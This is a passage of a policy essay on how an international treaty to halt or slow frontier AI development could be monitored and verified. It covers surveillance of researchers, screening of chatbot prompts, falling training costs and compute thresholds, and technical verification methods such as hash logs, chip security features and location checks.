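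The proposal would in effect have governments watch a limited group of specialists so that nobody has to watch everyone's computer. That is a serious argument for the restrictions, but it depends on the restrictions working. If forbidden research continued in secret and the results leaked, governments would still face dangerous home computers despite monitoring the specialists.

### How many people count as researchers?

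Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and allowed for companies that publish no such list. Probably only hundreds of these staff are critical to the most advanced work. A government could track that many people much as it tracks staff with access to nuclear secrets.

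Broader definitions of whom to monitor include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ roughly a million, although only a few thousand may be crucial to making better chips. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. In the 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

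The narrowest and widest groups differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, and officials would decide where between them the monitoring stops. The draft lets the technical staff change the definition of restricted research as conditions change, subject to a veto by the treaty's governing council. They would need some power like this because a new approach to AI could come from a field that nobody had thought to include. But if they added brain-inspired computing, for example, a neuroscientist could become a person of interest without changing their work.

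### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher's paper lists 28 measures in four groups. Eight would find or discourage covert projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves likely to do restricted research, such as today's AI companies. Five check what registered chips are doing. The last three are meant to prevent the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, and the spread of the relevant algorithms and data. The measures range from those that observe nobody, such as public warnings by national leaders, to highly intrusive ones, such as international search warrants and lie detectors.

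Whistleblowing is the least intrusive method, because an employee who knows of a secret project reports it and nobody has to watch the rest of the staff. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowing fails if everyone who knows about the project supports it or is too frightened to speak.

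In interviews, inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done restricted work since the ban. An official from the researcher's government might attend to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors, but under a repressive government the researcher may fear that official more than the inspectors. Scher also considers adding polygraph tests. Scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening, but Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. An innocent researcher who failed the test could then face closer surveillance on very poor evidence.

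Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company, the auditor would look at what people were writing and planning, and could learn a great deal unrelated to any violation.

Automated code review could reduce that exposure. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and show inspectors only the passages that seemed to break the rules. Inspectors would need to be sure that the organisation had submitted everything and that nobody could trick the system. Scher still counts automated methods among the best ways to monitor declared organisations.

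Employee-monitoring software records what people do on their work devices. Many companies already use it to prevent leaks, but Scher notes that letting outside inspectors oversee it would be new. To make evasion harder, an organisation could also require staff to work in secure rooms without their personal phones. These measures affect people who have done nothing suspicious, though they at least apply to a known workplace and group.

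Intelligence gathering has no such boundary. Agencies could intercept communications, examine financial records for signs of hiring or chip rental, and question people close to a researcher. Scher would use these methods on known high-risk people and organisations, and to find unknown ones. That search would require agencies to look through information about many people who turn out to be irrelevant.

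Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. Relying on whistleblowers is among the least intrusive methods on the list and using intelligence agencies is among the most, so a government cannot assume that more surveillance will bring more security. The law itself may also deter much of the research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though the figure is speculative and depends on whether people expect enforcement.

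Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these measures for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or "surveillance overreach". Even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. The paper catalogues options, and Scher says some may prove undesirable. Still, a government that adopted only the mild ones would struggle to prove to a suspicious rival that it had no secret project.

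### Screening everyone's prompts

The MIRI draft concentrates on training, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher, writing in June 2026, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking the models to do. Scher proposes software that checks every prompt, response and use of tools for restricted research and passes a case to a human reviewer only when necessary.

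AI companies already run systems like this for other purposes. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), OpenAI explains that its software refers threats to life and similar cases for "limited human review". More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the company has a vast number of conversations to check, but very few are referred to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Two hundred referrals would be about one that quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

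That ratio is one argument against calling this mass surveillance. For nearly everyone, no person reads the conversation and nothing happens as a result. Spam filters also examine all of a person's email, and few people object. Although the software scans every conversation, reviewers read only those it flags, and a well-designed system could keep no record of the others. The state would still have to go through the courts to see conversations that were not flagged. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that police in the United States need a warrant for both prompts and responses under the Stored Communications Act.

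However, the software examines everyone without any reason to suspect them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, explains that a valid warrant requires probable cause and a particular description of what the police want to search. Screening instead searches first and finds suspects afterwards. It also searches unusually revealing material. Stanford CIS describes the logs that AI companies keep as a "treasure trove for law enforcement", because people use chatbots as search engines and companions, and the most useful models retain the most information.

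A warrant requirement protects users less than it seems to, because it limits what the government can demand but not what a company may volunteer. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the next three months, it made more than 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative. The two figures measure different things, but voluntary reports already seem to be an important way for private conversations to reach the police.

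Monitoring can also flag innocent people by mistake. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts as well as dangerous ones. If software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ChatGPT users each week, human reviewers would read the conversations of 90,000 innocent people. Restricted AI research could be even harder to recognise than a threat, because a student's coding exercise may look much like part of a forbidden experiment.

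Users also cannot be confident that humans see only what the software flags. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. This was separate from safety screening, but a company that holds the conversations can find other reasons to read them.

AI companies also face pressure to report more conversations to the police. OpenAI had banned an account before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada but had not told the police, because it saw no evidence of imminent planning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community for not reporting it, according to Futurism. A case like this gives a company strong reasons to lower its threshold for reporting, and the people it reports unnecessarily are unlikely to attract as much attention as a killer it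 failed to report.

The spam filter works for the person whose mail it reads and reports to nobody else, which suggests a way to separate surveillance from other automated checks. Software that merely refuses a dangerous request is similar, since the conversation stays between the user and the machine. Software that passes a conversation to someone who can act against the user is carrying out surveillance, and if it checks every user, "mass surveillance" is a fair description. The small number of human readers makes the practice less harmful, but it is still surveillance. The US government has made a similar argument, according to EFF, insisting for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally while watching people abroad, although the people affected have lost their privacy either way.

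Even if the label is fair, the screening may well be justified if it prevents a mass killing. Much depends on who can change the list of things the software looks for. Scher thinks a company could add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder, because inference needs relatively few chips and the method gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all chips. A determined group could run an open-weight model on its own equipment while the software continued to check ordinary customers' conversations.

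Closing that gap would mean looking inside private computers, which would extend the regime to the general population. Neither Scher nor the MIRI draft proposes this, but AI is making it cheaper to watch a whole society. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes how an official could ask a language model to search enormous datasets for people who fit a profile, or for speech that suggests dissent. The US military has already clashed publicly with one supplier, Anthropic, over such uses. Anthropic's contract for a pilot project on classified systems had prohibited the use of its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

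## How falling costs widen the monitoring

A regime that monitors only large data centres can ignore most people because they cannot afford to train a dangerous model, but this becomes less true every year. The first system with a new ability is usually expensive because its developer needs many chips to discover what works. Researchers then find training methods that take fewer operations, and chip makers sell more operations for the same money. More people can then afford to train a system with that ability, which remains as dangerous as before.

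This trend is easy to miss because companies keep spending more on the best models to stay ahead. A chart by Toner shows that the cost of training the best model rises over time, while the cost of matching any particular model falls steeply once somebody has built it.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI systems at any given time. It can also target a fixed dangerous capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, however cheap that capability becomes.

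Toner calls export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose another policy that can target the frontier, in which AI companies would log every computing job and disclose how much of their computing goes into making models more capable. In one illustration, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. If the scheme covered only frontier companies, it would not need to extend to a student's computer, however powerful that computer became.

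To show what happens when controls target a fixed capability, Toner imagines a world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become "more and more invasive" and also less effective as it had to track more people and materials. Nuclear technology did not develop like this, but Toner thinks AI does. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

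### How fast the cost falls

That couple of years is a rule of thumb, and estimates of the underlying rate vary widely. The MIRI draft relies on an older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that it falls about sixfold.

They first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of operations in its training, *F*, and on the quality of its algorithms, *b*:

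*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

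The size of the fall is very uncertain. One Llama generation implies a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. A different measure, based on the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest capability, gives about ninefold. Sixfold is the better central estimate now, but the data do not rule out threefold.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, work that took 16 chips fits on one after ln 16 / ln *r* years. The other columns below use the same method. The last column also accounts for cheaper hardware, using an estimate cited in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much training performance each year.

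| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 chips' work fits on one | What took 10^26 FLOP fits under 10^24 | Hardware cost falls from $500,000 to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (for illustration) | 6.8 years | 11.4 years | 8.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 4.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Ninefold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

These times assume that the trend continues, that the single chip has enough memory for the job, and that its owner knows the new methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders may benefit later than the table shows.

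Small users may also gain less from each improvement. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale because they lack the data to test it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. If progress at the scale of a home computer were only 1.5-fold a year, the number of chips needed would take nearly seven years to fall from 16 to one.

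Other omissions make the table's estimates too conservative. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which may need much less compute than models trained from scratch. Progress could also speed up. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to advance faster as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

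### Sixteen chips against the treaty's limits

The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, so its limits depend on what 16 chips can do. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. The chips can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and at 50 per cent of that speed the times drop to about a week and almost two years.

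The approval rule therefore offers much weaker protection than the ban. An exempt owner who ignored the rule could cross its limit in under three weeks with no inspector on site. Crossing the ban's limit would take five years, and few people will run a secret experiment for that long.

Better algorithms lower that barrier even if everyone obeys the hardware rule. If algorithms became six times more efficient in a year, an ability that first took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^23, and the 16 chips could do it in ten months. With a threefold gain, they would need 20 months. To keep the five-year margin at the sixfold rate, the treaty would have to cut the exemption to about three chips after one year and to less than half a chip after two, which would have inspectors looking for powerful home computers.

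Scher and colleagues expect this erosion. They say models trained at the ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect, and they leave the thresholds open to change.

### What compute thresholds miss

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Much of it goes into experiments and generating training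 data, which a limit on single runs does not count.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. The reply is right. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take 16 H100s about 500 years. The disclosure weakens a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP much more than a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24.

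Anthropic's own answer is to lower the legal threshold. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks the change may affect Anthropic more than most because the company trains efficiently. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. A legislature would have to repeat the cut that often to keep the threshold at the same level of ability.

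David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOPs, would burden small developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times higher. He made that comparison days before Anthropic's disclosure, which shows that many Claude models are within a factor of ten of the threshold. His warning about the future is harder to dismiss. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks a bill with this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If ordinary start-ups come to train at 10^25, a law written for frontier companies will cover them too, unless it also considers a developer's size or legislators raise the threshold.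 A law against one dangerous ability would need a lower threshold at the same time.

Measuring something other than compute might help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values this measure for research but points out that it is unaffected by the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, where o3 scores 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, and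 outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. This would monitor a few companies much more closely without extending monitoring to anyone else.

Thresholds also miss the experiments that make training cheaper. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s. Nine used a negligible number of operations. The most important, the transformer, was developed on a single machine with eight older chips. Its published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in 28 hours.

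These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate what the research used. But they may overstate what it required, since scientists under a cap would waste less. The trend is more favourable to inspectors. The hardware behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that if this continued, the median would be about 1,000 H100s by 2028, a cluster large enough that inspectors could find it.

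### When the weights are public

Most of these calculations do not apply to open-weight models. Sixteen H100s would need about 25 years to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has to train it again because its weights are public. Access to a new ability then depends on how soon after it first appears somebody publishes a model that has it.

Toner describes the wait as months or years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. That is the gap between companies, and a company may delay publishing a model or never publish it. But several Chinese developers do release their weights, so six months is a reasonable guess at the shortest wait. That is shorter than any time in the table. Falling training costs matter most for abilities that every capable developer keeps private, and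 for shrinking a large public model into one that runs on a cheap computer.

### Follow the cost, slow it or accept it

Once a dangerous ability becomes cheap enough to develop without inspectors detecting it, a government that still wants to contain it can extend the monitoring to smaller users. It would register university clusters and small firms first, and owners of gaming computers later. Each extension would bring in far more innocent people for every offender caught than the one before. Inspections would also have to be closer, because inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a home computer is training a model or running a game.

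The government could instead restrict the research that lowers the cost. If progress slowed to a tenth its present speed, the number of chips needed would take about 15 years to fall from 16 to one, rather than a year and a half. This delay is the best argument for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, and Barnett's results show why a limit on hardware could not replace them.

Limiting the compute that large companies spend on research would be less intrusive than monitoring the researchers, because inspectors would only have to examine the companies' computing records. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 20 per cent, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, would slow progress by about 42 per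 cent if labour and total compute stayed the same. The limit would not stop a small group working outside those companies, and a 42 per cent slowdown is far from the nine-tenths reduction that would gain 15 years.

Automating research may change whom the restrictions affect. Scher notes that AI systems doing research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human scientists, especially if they run on consumer hardware. However, monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could leave most researchers alone if most of the automated research stayed on large registered clusters, where they could watch the machines. If it moved to home computers, monitoring it would again involve surveilling private life.

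The remaining option is to accept that restriction only delays the spread and decide separately how to use the time. The length of the delay depends heavily on who takes part. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor did. Falling costs therefore extend a regime to more countries as well as to smaller users.

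### Is escalation inevitable?

Critics of nonproliferation often argue that any such regime must end in total surveillance. The argument is strong when the regime targets a fixed capability. To keep that capability from everyone permanently, a government has to monitor cheaper and cheaper hardware as the cost of achieving it falls. At the threefold or sixfold rate, the monitoring reaches ordinary computers within a few years.

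Falling costs will increase the pressure to extend monitoring, but even here wider monitoring is not inevitable, because governments can decide to stop. The MIRI draft does this by letting people keep the open-weight models they have already downloaded. Progress at small scale may also be slow, or a new defence may make the ability much less dangerous before it becomes cheap.

The argument is much weaker for frontier targets, as Toner says when she excludes them from her case. Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier, and cheaper copies of last year's models do not increase that number, so closer oversight would mostly mean learning more about the same companies.

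But this holds only while the frontier keeps moving. A treaty that halts the leading developers fixes the capability that nobody may exceed, while the cost of reaching it keeps falling for everyone else. The MIRI draft starts with the few companies at the frontier, but once they stop, it has to keep everyone else below a fixed level of capability, as a ban on AI help with bioweapons would. Scher and colleagues say the halt might need to last decades. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after ten years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 1.7 × 10^19, which one H100 could complete in half a day. Nobody knows whether algorithms could improve that far, but the treaty would become hard to enforce long before they did. A slowdown that lets the leaders keep advancing would be less exposed to this problem, although rivals outside the agreement would steadily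 catch up.

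## Verifying compliance without exposing secrets

A treaty to halt or slow the leading AI developers would require American officials to check Chinese data centres and Chinese officials to check American ones. Neither government would sign unless it expected to detect any cheating by the other. But an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see things the host has good reason to hide, such as military work on the same chips.

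Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting arms of any kind is the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. A state could always open its territory until inspectors were sure to notice a violation, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain the obstacle. States refuse because the same access exposes their weaknesses. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least access that reliably detects cheating is no more than the most the inspected state can tolerate.

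In one model, a state could arm in secret while another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor detects secret arming in a given period. If τ is below a minimum, τ_min, the monitored state gains by cheating. If τ is above a maximum, τ_max, the monitor learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. When spying from outside is not enough, a deal exists only if τ_min ≤ τ_max.

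The minimum monitoring a deal needs rises when cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when the limit is zero. A halt to work on superintelligence would be like the limit of zero if one secret project could give its owner a decisive lead. The maximum monitoring the host can accept falls when it keeps other secrets in the same place. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is the best reason to work on verification that reveals less.

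Iraq shows what can happen when a state won't accept the inspections needed to verify its compliance. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission, but not armies or air forces.

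AI has some features of both cases. Outsiders can spot a large data centre, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces, so a close inspection could reveal a great deal. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but lawful computing can look like forbidden training, so an AI agreement may be harder to reach than the model suggests.

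### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union, which accused the United States of wanting to use inspectors as spies, offered three visits a year, while the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspections.

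Neither number came from a calculation about earthquakes. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, argued that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few, and that Moscow seemed to think three would do it no harm.

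Opponents of a ban also had a valid technical point, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction of the cavity and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Governments would have to agree on how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Anyone who disliked the agreement could present each imaginable evasion as proof that it was worthless.

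But governments' views of the risk can change. Coe and Vaynman describe two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. The two governments accepted inspections once they came to see them as less of a threat to their other secrets.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size before it begins. Both could continue to develop AI without either being taken by surprise. He argues that progress on one part of verifying such an agreement can set back another. If China, fearing espionage, gave inspectors only monthly totals of chip use, American officials would be less sure that it was complying. Opponents in Congress would use that doubt to demand more access,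 which would make China more afraid of espionage.

Advances in AI could speed up this cycle. Better software can find a hidden training run in less data, but it can also extract more secrets from the data it has. Reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how dependable a country's computers are. Because governments can store the records, the host must also consider what AI systems could infer from them five years later, and it may respond to better monitoring by sharing less.

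In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the access that inspectors need and the access that the host can tolerate. Agreement becomes harder only if the access the host can tolerate falls faster. Daley explains how that could happen but measures neither change, so his argument is more a warning about design than a forecast. The effect should depend heavily on what the host shares. Future software could extract far more from years of raw power readings than from a yes or no answer to one narrow question, which would reveal very little.

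Daley's own proposal is "filterability", in which the inspection equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The host would not have to rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest, and could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole regime against a hostile state.

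### Checking a computation without seeing it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, confirming that an operator's declarations are true and that the operator has declared everything. The proposals apply to thousands of AI chips running for months, so they could leave smaller users alone.

Verification starts with a log that nobody can alter without being detected. While a model trains, the data centre regularly saves a copy of its weights and computes a hash of each copy, which is a short string of characters. Any change to the copy would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Each log entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. Inspectors see the log and learn when the run took place and how far it went, while the weights, code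 and data stay with the operator. Such logs are already routine in software. Inspectors can use them to check that a record has not changed since the operator made it, but not whether the operator lied when making it.

To catch a lie, the inspectors choose parts of the run at random after they have received the hashes. The operator loads the saved weights, code and data for those parts onto a separate cluster, which repeats the training and reports to the inspectors whether the result matches the next saved copy. This keeps the secrets safe only if both governments trust the cluster. The host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect that it always reports a match. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computers "a tall order". Engineers also have to deal with chips that give slightly different results for the same calculation and operators who design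 code and data to fool the test.

Chips could produce some of the evidence themselves. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner. A more secure chip could record what it ran and sign the record with a private key locked inside it. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most complete view of a chip's activity. But inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, which would be hard for Chinese officials examining Nvidia hardware or American officials examining Huawei's.

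Devices outside the chip avoid part of this difficulty, because both governments could examine them before use. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange and compares it with the declared job. Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, so inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Some of these devices could fit onto existing hardware. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. It could save snapshots of a chip's memory, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

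These devices make up three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose. The other three rely on people and overlap with the monitoring of researchers. Each layer is meant to provide separate evidence, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What the inspector learns | What can stay hidden | What the inspector or host must trust | How ready it was in 2025 |
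|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Whether chips ran what the operator declared | Weights, code and data | The chip's designer and maker, and the protection of its key | Basic features exist, but stronger ones need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | The traffic itself, if analysis takes place in a sealed system | The tap and the computers that analyse its data | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
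| Analog sensors | Whether total activity matches the declarations | The content of the computations | The sensors, their enclosures and the cluster that repeats the work | Needs research, though it could suit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | What a member of staff reports | Most other information, if the programme is narrow and private | That someone who knows will speak | Could start with little preparation |
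| Interviews | What staff say about compliance | Subjects outside the agreed questions | That accomplices cannot lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can discover | Only what the host manages to conceal | The agency, whose findings other countries cannot easily check | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The methods that would reveal the least are therefore the least ready. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement reached soon would probably be more intrusive than one reached after several years of engineering.

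### Proving that a run stayed below the limit

Suppose a treaty uses the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and an operator with 10,000 H100s declares one training run in a 30-day month. The model has 40 billion weights and trains on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations for each weight and token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

or just under half the limit.

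The inspectors first test whether the declaration is true. The log divides the run into 10,000 segments, and the inspectors repeat a random sample of them on the trusted cluster. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would have a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one false entry. If only 1 per cent were false, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same probability, which is still only 3 per cent of the run.

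It is much harder to show that the data centre did not also carry out a larger run in secret. Its chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. At a high but realistic speed of 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 278,000 chip-hours, or less than 4 per cent of the total. The operator must therefore account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time. It could let inspectors repeat samples of its other jobs, and use power sensors to show that chips reported as idle were idle.

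Small gaps also add up, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later. If 1 per cent of the time went unexplained every month, a secret run could pass the ceiling in four months. Four data centres of this size with the same gap could pass it in one month if their owner found a way to train across all of them.

An operator could also hide secret work by overstating how inefficiently its chips run. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the declared run would take about 133,000 chip-hours, but an honest operator might report 333,000, because chips often train at 40 per cent of that speed. A dishonest operator could report the same figure, finish the declared run at full speed and use the other 200,000 chip-hours to do 72 per cent of a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, since inspectors need to know how efficiently a given cluster could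 do a given job and how much power it should use.

Inspectors never see the weights or the training data, but even a successful proof reveals the model's size, the amount of data and the speed of the hardware, which leading companies often keep secret. A zero-knowledge protocol, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing anything else, could in principle show only that the total computation was below the limit.

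If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy this entire data centre for almost four months, and rough accounts would be enough to rule it out. As better algorithms push governments towards lower ceilings, inspectors will need more exact accounts of how operators use their chips. These accounts would not reveal a second, undeclared data centre, which is why Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

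### Location checks and remote shut-off

Most of these methods have no treaty to verify yet, but the US Congress wants to use location checks against smuggling. In the signal-based version, a server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds over optical fibre, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the key as the main weakness, because a thief could put the key in another device near the server that answers instead.

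In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters guard advanced chips against diversion (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The approved version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method. Rehman objects that the audits on the list are only "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

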